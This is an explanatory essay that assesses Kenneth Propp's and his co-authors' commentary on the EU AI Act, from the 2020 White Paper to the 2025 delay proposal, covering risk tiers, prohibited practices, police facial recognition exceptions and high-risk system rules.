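# Kenneth Propp's analysis of the EU AI Act's design and risk-based structure

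## Kenneth Propp, the EU AI Act and his first reading of the plan

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, call it the first omnibus AI regulation worldwide. Companies' duties under the Act grow with the risk posed by each use of AI. The Act bans a few uses, sets detailed requirements for a larger group, and places few or no requirements on most. Kenneth Propp, an American lawyer who used to represent the US government on digital law in Brussels, began writing about the law before it had a text. His articles cover the period from the European Commission's first plan in 2020 to its November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act, so readers can check many of his judgements against later events.

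### Propp's career and writings

Propp was a lawyer at the US State Department, where he specialised in international criminal law and in trade and investment law, and he served as legal adviser to the US embassy in Germany. From 2011 to 2015 he was legal counselor at the US Mission to the EU. According to his Atlantic Council biography, *Kenneth Propp*, he led the US government's engagement there on privacy law and digital regulation, and advised on trade negotiations with the EU. From 2016 to 2018, according to a conference biography also titled *Kenneth Propp*, he was director of trade policy at BSA | The Software Alliance, an association of major software companies. He now teaches EU law at Georgetown University, is a fellow of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and advises companies on transatlantic digital policy. Neither biography names these companies, which may well have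 money at stake in how strict the Act is.

He has written about the Act mostly with two co-authors: Mark MacCarthy, a fellow of the Brookings Institution who also teaches at Georgetown, and Frances Burwell, a fellow of the Atlantic Council. Six texts deal with it:

- March 2020: MacCarthy and Propp (2020), in *The EU’s White Paper on AI*, reviewed the Commission's first plan for the legal website Lawfare.
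- June 2020: Burwell and Propp gave the same plan a paragraph in the Atlantic Council's *The European Union and the Search for Digital Sovereignty*.
- April 2021: MacCarthy and Propp (2021), in *Machines Learn That Brussels Writes the Rules*, went through the draft law about a week after its release.
- October 2022: Burwell and Propp (2022), in *Digital Sovereignty in Practice*, described the bill among a dozen or so other EU digital measures.
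- December 2023: Propp joined Burwell, Brookie and colleagues, in *Experts react*, with a short comment on the political deal.
- December 2025: MacCarthy and Propp (2025), in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, assessed the Commission's proposal to delay and amend the Act.

Of the six pieces, Propp wrote only the December 2023 comment alone. The other five do not distinguish his views from his co-author's. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026), a later article he also wrote alone, covers a different bill, on cloud services, and does not discuss the AI Act.

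### How the Act became law

Most EU laws begin with a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the 27 member states sit, then each settle their own position on it. Negotiators from all three institutions meet behind closed doors in a trilogue to agree on a common text, which the institutions then formally adopt. Kaminski and Selbst liken the trilogue to a conference on a bill in the US Congress, but more complicated because three bodies have to agree.

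The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies and citizens directly. (A directive, the other main kind of EU law, instructs member states to pass their own laws.) Its articles and annexes are binding. The recitals before them explain the law's purpose, and the EU's Court of Justice relies heavily on them when it interprets the text.

The European Commission started the process with its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation document of 19 February 2020, and proposed a draft law on 21 April 2021. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023. Radel-Cormann (2024) reported in *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* that the two reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply later.

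The Council of the EU draws the Act's risk tiers, or levels of regulation, as a pyramid with four layers. The top layer is prohibited practices, which are uses of AI that the Act bans, such as social scoring. The second is high-risk systems, such as software for recruiting staff, which companies may put on the market only if they meet the Act's detailed requirements. Chatbots are in the "limited risk" layer, where the Act requires little more than telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Spam filters are in the bottom layer, "minimal risk", where the Act adds no rules.

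Kaminski and Selbst count three risk categories rather than four, and compare them to a traffic light: red for the bans, yellow for high-risk systems and green for everything else. They add, crediting the legal scholar Nicolas Petit, that the comparison has limits because one system can fall into several categories at once. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, fit the scheme badly. Lawmakers wrote separate rules for them after the release of ChatGPT.

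### The White Paper: one line between high risk and the rest

The Commission's February 2020 plan was cruder. It divided AI into high-risk applications and all others, and set two conditions for classifying an application as high-risk.

The first condition was that an application belong to a sector where "significant risks can be expected". The future law would contain an exhaustive list of such sectors, open to periodic review. The Commission's initial candidates were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. The second condition was that the application be used in a way that made significant risks likely. The Commission had in mind uses with legal or similarly significant effects on a person or company, uses that could cause injury, death or serious damage, and uses whose effects people could not reasonably avoid. An application had to meet both conditions. A program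 that looks for tumours in scans would do so, while one that books hospital appointments would meet the first but probably not the second.

Certain uses would also count as "high-risk as such", even outside the listed sectors. The Commission presented these as exceptional and gave three examples: recruitment and other situations affecting workers' rights, specific applications affecting consumer rights, and facial recognition. But employers in every sector recruit, so the exception was wide from the start, and by the April 2021 draft it had in effect become the general approach. That draft listed sensitive purposes, such as employment, education and credit scoring, alongside AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety law.

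The Commission wanted high-risk systems to undergo an "objective, prior conformity assessment", a check before sale or use that the system met requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight. The duty would fall on developers and deployers (the organisations that use a system in their work) wherever they had their headquarters. Notified bodies, which are testing organisations that member states designate, would carry out the assessments. A system that kept learning after its release might need a new assessment. If the training data didn't meet the requirements, the developer might have to retrain the system inside the EU.

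### Why MacCarthy and Propp approved

MacCarthy and Propp published their review on 5 March 2020, two weeks after the White Paper. Early press reports had focused on the Commission's omission of a three-to-five-year moratorium on facial recognition that had appeared in an earlier draft. MacCarthy and Propp thought the rest of the paper deserved more attention, and they called its framework a "sensible and thoughtful" basis for legislation. They use the word "balanced" only in their headline and never explain what the plan balances, but two reasons for their approval are clear.

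MacCarthy and Propp argued that the Commission was responding to a widespread worry that automated systems had come into use without proper vetting, and they gave examples. Independent researchers had found bias in facial recognition software after its release, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had confirmed it. A Dutch court had ruled that a system for detecting welfare fraud violated human rights, but only after the government had started using it. A journalist had exposed bias in the scores that many US authorities use to predict reoffending. A researcher had found racial bias in a healthcare algorithm that had been running for years. In each case an outsider discovered the fault late. These cases are a good argument for checking systems earlier, but they do not show that an assessment before sale would have caught the faults, a question MacCarthy and Propp did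 not take up.

The other reason is the plan's restraint. MacCarthy and Propp wrote that the Commission favoured selective rules by sector over the comprehensive method of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016, though Americans might caricature the plan as more of Brussels's "rules first" habit. The Commission did not want to create new rights for individuals, and it would leave the powers of existing regulators in finance, medicines, aviation and other fields unchanged. MacCarthy and Propp saw a similarity to guidance that the White House had proposed for American agencies, which also left AI to each sector's regulators.

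MacCarthy and Propp's most developed reservation concerned the definition of AI. The Commission's wording was broad enough to include older statistical methods such as linear regression, but its rhetoric suggested that it was mainly worried about machine learning. They thought a focus on machine learning would miss real dangers. Existing reoffending scores use ordinary regression and still create a substantial risk of discrimination against African Americans. They therefore wanted the requirements to cover all high-risk automated decision-making, whatever the technique, and pointed to a Canadian directive and a 2019 US bill as models. They got much of this, at least in the April 2021 draft. As they noted at the time, its definition covered the traditional statistical techniques used for credit and reoffending scores.

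MacCarthy and Propp mostly cited other people's views on the two-way split. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had objected that the requirements would apply either in full or not at all, and had suggested modest duties for systems of moderate risk. MacCarthy and Propp called the suggestion helpful. They also cited a German expert commission that wanted several levels of regulation, from extra transparency through licensing to a complete or partial ban on applications with "an untenable potential for harm".

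MacCarthy and Propp considered enforcement the least finished part of the plan. The White Paper did not specify who would decide whether a new algorithm was high-risk, and the technology industry was worried about access to source code and having to store data in Europe. They nonetheless expected the February ideas to shape the final law. They warned that the process would be slow, since the debate over the GDPR had taken five years. The AI Act took about four and a half years from the White Paper to entry into force, and prior assessment of high-risk systems remained central to it.

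### The American objection

Michael Kratsios, then the US government's chief technology officer, was much less impressed. At a Hudson Institute event the day after the White Paper came out, he said that the Commission "clumsily attempts to bucket" AI technologies as high-risk or not high-risk, according to Nextgov's *White House Tech Chief Calls Europe’s AI Principles Clumsy Compared to U.S. Approach*. Kratsios wanted a spectrum, with heavy scrutiny for some AI and little or none for a good deal of it. He thought the rules for a drone should differ from those for medical diagnostics, and he did not want regulators to impose the same twelve requirements on every high-risk technology.

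Aaron Cooper of BSA, the association Propp had left in 2018, told Nextgov that it was too early for that verdict. He said that a white paper is not a regulatory framework and that the two buckets "aren't unusual." He pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration also has special procedures for software in medical devices because of the risks involved.

Kratsios's position was closer to MacCarthy and Propp's than their tone suggests. He asked for rules that were risk-based, use-based and sector-specific, and MacCarthy and Propp had described the Commission's plan as risk-based and sector-specific. Both sides also saw a weakness in having only two categories. Kratsios expected more gradation to lead to lighter regulation, whereas Crumpler's proposal would have added duties for systems that the White Paper left alone.

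Propp's complaint about the two risk categories became outdated fourteen months later, when the Commission proposed bans above the high-risk tier and light transparency duties below it. MacCarthy and Propp praised the proposal's "sound risk-based structure". Propp's complaint about uniform treatment remains more relevant. The Commission had conceded in the White Paper that the right degree of human oversight would vary from case to case, but high-risk systems under the final Act still share one framework. Kaminski and Selbst also see a problem there, arguing that predicting and measuring harm works well enough for physical safety but much less well for human rights.

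### The two reports with Burwell

In June 2020 Burwell and Propp discussed the White Paper again in their Atlantic Council brief on "digital sovereignty", the EU's ambition to depend less on foreign technology and to write its own digital rules. They were wary of that ambition and asked whether it would lead to a "Fortress Europe" that favoured European companies over American ones. But they found the AI plan "nuanced and modest", though they added that much would depend on how the rules changed during the legislative process. The brief is weak as a second opinion because its summary of the plan closely follows the March article and cites it. Their caveat was sensible, however, since the Act's rules on general-purpose AI, for example, had no counterpart in the plan.

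In October 2022, Burwell and Propp described the bill in one paragraph of their report. They divided AI under the bill into high-risk and limited-risk, with most applications in the lighter category and a few "exceptionally egregious" uses banned. They were right about the proportions. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements at all, a figure the European Commission (2025) still gives in its FAQ. Their "limited-risk" label is less accurate. Officially, the term covers systems such as chatbots, which are subject to a duty, while the European Commission places the vast majority of systems one level lower, under minimal or no risk. A reader of the 2022 report could therefore conclude that most AI would face some light regulation, when most would face none under this law. Burwell and Propp also wrote that imports incorporating AI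 would have to go through a conformity assessment, but in the Commission's draft that obligation applied only to high-risk systems.

They noted that Parliament and the Council had yet to agree on their final positions, and expected a finished law in 2023. The two institutions then set out their opening positions and reached a political deal that December. Propp's published commentary doesn't discuss those opening positions until after the deal. His December 2023 comment addresses them only on police use of facial recognition.

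## The banned uses and the 2023 compromise on police facial recognition

Article 5 of the Act lists the prohibited practices, and police use of facial recognition is among them. The White Paper had no such list. The European Commission's *AI Act* proposal of April 2021 introduced one, with four bans:

- AI that uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm.
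- AI that exploits a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability, with the same kind of distortion and harm.
- Social scoring by public authorities or on their behalf. This means rating people's trustworthiness over time from their behaviour or personality, where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to what they did.
- Police use of live facial recognition and similar tools in publicly accessible places, except for certain purposes. The legal term is "real-time" remote biometric identification: identifying people at a distance by physical features such as the face, without significant delay.

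Only the ban on police facial recognition had a list of exceptions. In slides for the Council of the European Union, the Commission described its bans as "deliberately narrow to remain proportionate and not hinder innovation".

### Why MacCarthy and Propp had doubts

In their April 2021 review, MacCarthy and Propp wrote that the bans sounded stern but that there might be "less here than meets the eye". They thought the bans on manipulation and exploitation were aimed at "dark patterns", design tricks that lead users to act against their own interests, for example by giving a website more personal data than it needs. But the effect of these bans would depend on how regulators later decided which systems were manipulative or exploitative.

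That is true, although it is true of many laws, and companies have to obey a ban before any regulator has interpreted it. The draft's definition of harm was a bigger obstacle. A user tricked into sharing data rarely suffers physical or psychological harm, so the ban would have missed most dark patterns. Lawmakers later widened the ban. Under the final Article 5, as published by the Council of the European Union, it also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and requires only "significant" harm. However, the system must also "appreciably" impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. Regulators and courts therefore still have much to decide.

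MacCarthy and Propp called the ban on social scoring "a matter of optics", a way to declare that European values reject the systems reportedly under development in China. They did not discuss whether any European authority had such a system, which would have been a good test of their claim. Their judgement fits the 2021 draft better than the final law. The Council wanted to extend the ban to private companies, according to *Council of EU*, a European Commission notice on the Council's December 2022 position. The final Act does so, and the ban can now affect ordinary business. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, writes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that a credit scoring system is illegal if it meets the conditions of the social scoring ban and high-risk if it does not.

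MacCarthy and Propp's other doubts concerned the police. The draft allowed police to use live identification to look for crime victims, prevent a terrorist attack and find suspects in serious crimes. The legal scholar Ni Loideain (2021) also considered these purposes broadly defined. MacCarthy and Propp gave the example of the French authorities, who could use facial recognition to search a train station for suspects after a North African Islamist group had threatened to set off a bomb. The ban also did not appear to cover searches of pictures and video that the police already had, so police in a member state might be able to identify suspects after the event, as the FBI did after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

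They expected these concessions to disappoint civil liberties advocates but satisfy the member states, which were worried about terrorism and internal security. The advocates were disappointed, but the member states soon asked for more concessions.

### What the Council and Parliament wanted

In December 2022 the member states agreed in the Council to seek wider exceptions. According to CDT Europe, a digital rights group, they wanted to let police also use live identification against threats to critical infrastructure and people's health, and for further offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years.

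In June 2023, Parliament instead voted for a total ban on live identification in public places. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that campaigned for the ban, reports in *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) that negotiators from all seven political groups had agreed to it. According to Pingen's *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act* (2023), Parliament also wanted to allow searches of recorded footage only for prosecuting serious crimes and only after a judge had given permission. These limits would have closed most of the gap that MacCarthy and Propp had noticed.

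The two institutions were therefore further apart than when the Commission made its proposal. They held four rounds of talks between June and October 2023 without settling the bans or the police exceptions, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an analysis of the deal by the Council's presidency. They reached agreement only in the fifth round, in December.

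### Propp's account of the deal

Propp's comment appeared a few days later in the Atlantic Council collection by Burwell and colleagues. He wrote that civil libertarians, who were well represented in Parliament, feared a "panopticon", a society in which the authorities can watch everyone. The member states insisted that their police be able to use live identification at high-profile events such as the 2024 Paris Olympics. According to Propp, foundation models and police use of AI were the last two issues to be resolved.

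Propp wrote that the result seemed to be "a classic EU legislative compromise". He thought the final list of exceptions was "quite close" to the one the Commission originally proposed. The text was not yet public, and he said the precise details were unknown. He relied on the Council's one-sentence summary of the exceptions. The presidency did not send the full text to the member states' representatives until 26 January 2024.

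Propp also predicted that the compromise was "bound to have an impact on the US debate". This prediction is hard to check because he did not say what kind of impact and saw no realistic prospect of federal action.

### The exceptions in 2021 and in the final Act

His claim about the exceptions is easier to test. The table compares the European Commission's draft with the final Article 5. The draft's count of 32 offences comes from *FR in EC Draft Regulation* (2021), a chart of the draft's rules on facial recognition, and the final count of 16 comes from the European Commission's *Annex II*, the Act's official list.

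| | April 2021 draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and missing people | Specific potential victims of any crime, including missing children | Specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and any missing person |
| Threats to life or physical safety | Specific, substantial and imminent | No change |
| Terrorist attacks | Specific, substantial and imminent threat | "Genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat |
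| Suspects | 32 types of offence, if the maximum sentence is at least three years | 16 types of offence, if the maximum sentence is at least four years |
| Prior authorisation | From a court or independent authority; in urgent cases police may ask during or after use | From a court or independent authority; in urgent cases police must ask within 24 hours |
| After a refusal | No specific rule | Police must stop at once and delete the data and results |
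| Registration | No duty on police | Police must register the system in an EU database, with a short delay possible in urgent cases |
| Reporting | No specific rule | Police must notify two national authorities of each use, and the Commission publishes annual reports |

Propp was right about the list of permitted uses, which has the same three purposes in the same order as the original proposal: finding victims, preventing attacks and finding suspects. Lawmakers halved the number of qualifying offences, removing fraud and corruption among others, and raised the sentence threshold by a year. They also loosened the rules by letting police search for missing adults who are not thought to be crime victims and by no longer requiring a terrorist attack to be imminent. The compromise left out both Parliament's total ban and the Council's separate exceptions for critical infrastructure and health.

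The conditions for using those exceptions changed much more. Under Article 5(2), police may use live identification only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, and they must first assess the effects on fundamental rights. Under Article 5(3), the authorising body must limit the time, place and people involved, and nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. Police also need a national law that permits live identification, as the draft also required, and the ban is complete in countries without one. Member states may pass stricter rules than the Act's.

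MacCarthy and Propp's train station example would probably still be lawful if France had passed the necessary law, because a foreseeable bombing is a permitted reason to use facial recognition. But the police would need to be looking for particular suspects and could not scan the crowd just to find out who was there. A large event like the Olympics is not a sufficient reason by itself. The Paris Games did not test this because they ended in August 2024, six months before the ban took effect.

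Readers of Propp's comment would therefore have had a good idea of when police may use live identification but known little about the conditions, which he could hardly have described without the text.

### Recorded footage

The final Act leaves recorded footage out of the bans and treats systems that search it as high-risk. Paragraph 10 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, which covers deployers' duties, sets the rules for police. Police who use such a system to search for a suspect or a convicted person must get authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. They may not search footage in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. They must also record each use in the police file and report on their use every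 year.

A large exception lets police make an "initial identification of a potential suspect" without authorisation if they base it on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Identifying unknown rioters filmed inside a parliament would seem to qualify. MacCarthy and Propp's 2021 statement that the law "might allow" what the FBI did after the Capitol riot now looks cautious. Parliament's version would have required a judge's permission and a serious crime, but under the final Act any criminal offence is enough.

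Even these safeguards do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems to December 2027.

### Komaitis's objection

Konstantinos Komaitis, another Atlantic Council fellow, was much more worried about the deal than Propp. Writing in the same collection, he argued that its exceptions could "create the conditions for AI to be used for mass surveillance purposes". The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools could still leave police free to use the technology. Police also had exemptions from the ban on biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by their physical features). Governments could also abuse the exemption for national security. During the final talks, 70 civil society groups and 34 experts had urged the negotiators not to trade away citizens' rights.

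Komaitis did not have the text either. He was right about emotion recognition, which the Act bans only at work and in education. He was also right that national security is outside the Act, although the Future of Privacy Forum points out that this applies only to systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. A company that sells the same system to the police has to comply. He was less accurate about biometric categorisation. He thought its exemptions would let police prevent attacks and identify kidnapping victims, but in the final Act those purposes appear in the rules on live identification.

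His fear of mass surveillance is harder to dismiss than the Act's wording might suggest. Police must be searching for a particular person, but to find that person, a camera has to scan the face of everyone who walks past. Cameras that a city installs for lawful searches can also be used for unlawful ones, and residents depend on the authorising body and the national regulators to prevent this.

Propp did not say in 2023 whether he thought the balance was right. He and Komaitis largely agree on the facts. In 2021, Propp and MacCarthy named the Commission's exceptions as a reason to doubt the ban. If the final list of exceptions is close to the Commission's, much of that doubt still applies.

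### The bans added by 2024

The final Act has eight bans rather than four. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a law chapter on Article 5, says that the EU's data protection bodies and campaign groups such as Access Now played an important part in protecting fundamental rights while the law was being made. The new bans cover:

- Predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that rests on facts linked to a crime.
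- Building or expanding facial recognition databases by collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.
- Inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Sorting individuals by biometric data to work out their race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data remains legal.

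MacCarthy and Propp's 2021 warning also applies to some of these bans. The Council of the European Union's presidency assured member states that the ban on biometric categorisation was "very limited" and the one on predictive policing "limited and targeted". Only the ban on collecting face images has no stated exception, though it covers only "untargeted" collection. In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

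### The bans since February 2025

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. National authorities could enforce them from 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

On 4 February 2025, two days after companies had to start complying, the Commission published guidelines on what the bans cover. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission reads the bans broadly, applying them to general-purpose AI systems as well as to systems built for one task. A provider must not sell a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and a deployer can be responsible for misuse. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans in Article 5 mean. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also advises in *Prohibited practices* that each system needs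 its own assessment. MacCarthy and Propp's point about manipulation therefore still stands, because companies have more guidance than in 2021 but no ruling from the court.

Responsibility for enforcing the bans is scattered. Ireland, for example, plans to divide it among its central bank, workplace relations commission, media regulator and data protection commission. In early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement or other regulatory action under them. This fits MacCarthy and Propp's warning about dependence on regulators, but it is weak evidence for it, because the authorities had had their powers for only about six months and some companies may have quietly withdrawn banned products.

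## The rules for high-risk systems and the gaps found in 2021

Most of the Act consists of rules for high-risk systems. In their April 2021 review, MacCarthy and Propp liked the design of these rules but found four gaps. The rules put little burden on large technology companies, people would often not learn that AI had assessed them, nobody had to publish a test for discrimination, and most companies would check their own systems in private. Lawmakers responded to all four before 2024, with mixed results.

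### Two ways to become high-risk

Under the draft, an AI system could be high-risk because of the product it belonged to. This applied to safety components of machinery, toys, medical devices and other goods already under EU safety law, if that law required an outside body to check the product.

A system could also be high-risk because of its purpose. Annex III of the draft listed sensitive uses under eight headings, including remote biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to benefits and credit, and parts of policing, immigration control and justice. The final Act keeps both routes and also has eight headings.

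The Commission could add uses to the list without the full legislative process, but only under the eight existing headings. A new heading would need a new law. MacCarthy and Propp described this power as a way to keep the law up to date, but it was narrower than they suggested.

### A hiring system under the draft

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it. Employment is on the list, so the software is high-risk. The software company is the provider and has most of the duties.

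While building the software, the company must identify the risks to applicants, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. Its training data must be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" and suit the people the software will rank, so data on engineers would be a poor basis for ranking cashiers. The company must write technical documentation covering the design, the data and the test results, and the software must keep logs. The company must also give the supermarket instructions that state how accurate the software is, including for the groups of people it will assess. The supermarket's recruiters must be able to override the ranking or stop the system, and the design should help them avoid trusting it too readily.

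The company then carries out its own conformity assessment in three steps. It verifies that its quality management system meets the legal requirements. It compares the technical documentation with the rules on matters such as data, oversight and accuracy. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software match the documentation. If all three checks succeed, the company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark found on many European products and registers the software in an EU database. It can then start selling the software.

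After the sale, the company must collect data on how the software performs and correct or withdraw it if it no longer complies. It must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but if the software keeps learning, changes the company planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial. If the supermarket itself makes a substantial change, it takes over the provider's duties. Otherwise, the supermarket mainly has to follow the instructions, keep the logs and report problems.

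The final Act keeps this sequence but relaxes the data standard. As Kaminski and Selbst note, data now need to be "sufficiently representative" and free of errors only "to the best extent possible". The Act still does not specify how accurate hiring software must be, only that its accuracy must be "appropriate". Harmonised standards, which private European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply such details. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law, so Kaminski and Selbst expect the standards to become the rules in practice.

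### Why MacCarthy and Propp thought the structure sound

MacCarthy and Propp defended their phrase "sound risk-based structure" only briefly. They regarded the check before sale and the monitoring after it as important innovations, and they thought the requirements were realistic. They agreed with the Commission that many careful companies already worked this way, and compared the rules to the governance that US financial regulators expect for models used by the companies they supervise.

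The comparison works well for the paperwork but less well for supervision. A bank that uses a model to estimate loan losses is also expected to document, test and monitor it. MacCarthy and Propp did not name a particular rule, but under the Federal Reserve's best-known guidance on the subject, from 2011, the people who validate a model should have some independence from those who build it. Bank examiners also look at the results. The draft did not require the hiring company's assessors to be independent of its developers, and a regulator might never review the company's documentation.

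### Big Tech and general-purpose models

The 2021 high-risk list did not include the algorithms behind social media, search, online shopping or app stores. MacCarthy and Propp concluded that Big Tech emerged "virtually unscathed". A regulator might decide that some recommendation or advertising systems fell under the ban on manipulation, but the draft did not guarantee this.

This was slightly overstated, since a large company that sells hiring or credit software has the same duties as a small one. MacCarthy and Propp suggested that the omission was because the EU had recently proposed two other laws aimed at the big platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

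In June 2023, Parliament voted to close part of the gap by adding the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, which choose the posts that users see, to the high-risk list. The negotiators dropped the idea, and the only similar entry in the final list covers systems intended to influence elections. The Digital Services Act instead requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems. The Commission cannot easily reverse the decision, because social media recommendations in general do not fit under any of the list's eight headings.

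The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by purpose, so it had no obvious place for a model that can write essays, code and medical advice. Lawmakers later covered the big AI developers through separate rules, which the alarm over ChatGPT only partly explains. The Council's position of December 2022, issued just six days after ChatGPT came out, already contained provisions on general-purpose AI. The Council wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to such systems and leave the details to the Commission.

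Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed direct duties for developers of foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and argued for codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a start-up to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The December compromise set basic duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

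Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build the model into their own products. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but not the copyright duties.

Articles 51, 52 and 55 cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, taking account of their abilities and number of users. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties also apply to open-source models. The conformity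 assessment does not apply to the models themselves, and the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises them.

These rules close about half of the gap. They give Google and Meta duties as developers of AI models, but the algorithms that rank Google's search results and Facebook's posts are still outside the high-risk tier.

### Telling people that AI has assessed them

The draft required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot, when a system was reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data, and when a realistic image or video was fake. MacCarthy and Propp objected that it did not require anyone to tell people when an algorithm assessed them for a job, a loan, a school place or public benefits. The draft's "transparency" rules for high-risk systems benefited the organization that bought the software, such as a supermarket hiring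 staff, rather than the applicants the software ranked.

The analysis did not mention that the GDPR already gave people some rights to information about fully automated decisions. But those rights may not apply if a recruiter looks at a ranking before rejecting someone, so the GDPR did not fully close the gap.

The EU's data protection authorities made a similar complaint in June 2021, calling the absence of affected individuals a "blind spot". Kaminski and Selbst credit them with the right to an explanation that lawmakers later added. The final Act has two provisions that matter to a job applicant:

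- Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when they use a listed high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make those decisions.
- Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

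This is the most complete of the four repairs. A rejected applicant would learn that the supermarket had used AI and could ask what part it played. But the Act does not give the applicant a right to a new decision or a right to sue the software company. The applicant can complain to a national authority or rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

The courts will have to decide how much a deployer must explain. In a dispute over automated mobile phone billing, a Bulgarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Article 86 entitles customers to know how the company calculated their bills, and whether a judge may demand the source code. Phone billing is not on the high-risk list, so the case may do little to clarify job applicants' right to an explanation.

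### Testing for discrimination

MacCarthy and Propp noticed that the draft's recitals often mentioned algorithmic bias but its binding articles contained little about it. They wanted developers to conduct and publish disparate impact assessments, which compare a system's effects on different groups. For the hiring software, this could mean checking whether it rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The draft allowed providers to use sensitive data, such as race, to detect bias, and required documentation of "potentially discriminatory impacts", but they thought neither rule clearly required the assessment.

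They were right about that, but they underestimated the draft. Their review does not mention that Article 10 required providers to examine their data for possible biases. Article 13 also required the instructions to describe the system's performance for the people or groups it was meant to assess. A provider could still have complied without comparing rejection rates for men and women.

The final Article 10 is stronger because it requires providers to look for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Providers may still use sensitive personal data for this when strictly necessary. But the article concerns the data used to train and test the system, and does not require providers to publish a comparison of outcomes.

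Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must carry out before first using a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, and what they will do if something goes wrong, then report the results to the national authority.

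Ordinary private employers are not on that list. A city council that used the hiring software would have to do the assessment, but the supermarket would not, even if it rejected far more people. Lawmakers accepted MacCarthy and Propp's concern on this point, but an assessment of fundamental rights does not necessarily include the statistical comparison that the two wanted.

### Self-assessment and the public database

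MacCarthy and Propp called the conformity assessment "significantly less protective and revealing than it appears". Most providers of listed systems would carry out this procedure themselves, and the public would see only a mark on the product. They thought outside bodies would have to assess facial identification systems, but Article 43 of the draft let providers of biometric systems assess themselves if they had followed harmonised standards in full.

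Under the final Act, providers of hiring, credit and most other listed systems still assess themselves, and biometric providers can still choose self-assessment if they follow the standards. Outside checks are mainly for AI in products that already needed them. Kaminski and Selbst report that European scholars and activists see this as a sign that the EU doesn't take fundamental rights seriously enough. As in the draft, the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new law.

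MacCarthy and Propp got one detail wrong when they wrote that a provider could withhold even its declaration of conformity from the public. Article 60 of the draft set up a public database of listed high-risk systems, and Annex VIII required providers to upload a copy of the declaration to it. The hiring company would have had to publish both its declaration and its instructions for use, including their accuracy figures. MacCarthy and Propp's review does not mention the database. Article 48 seems to support their claim, since it only required providers to keep the declaration available to the authorities. But the claim was correct only for AI in regulated products, which providers did not have to register.

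Their main complaint still holds despite the mistake. A declaration of conformity is a short form with the system's name, the provider's details, a statement that the system complies and a list of any standards used. It does not explain how the provider reached that conclusion. The authorities could request the test reports, but applicants and journalists could not.

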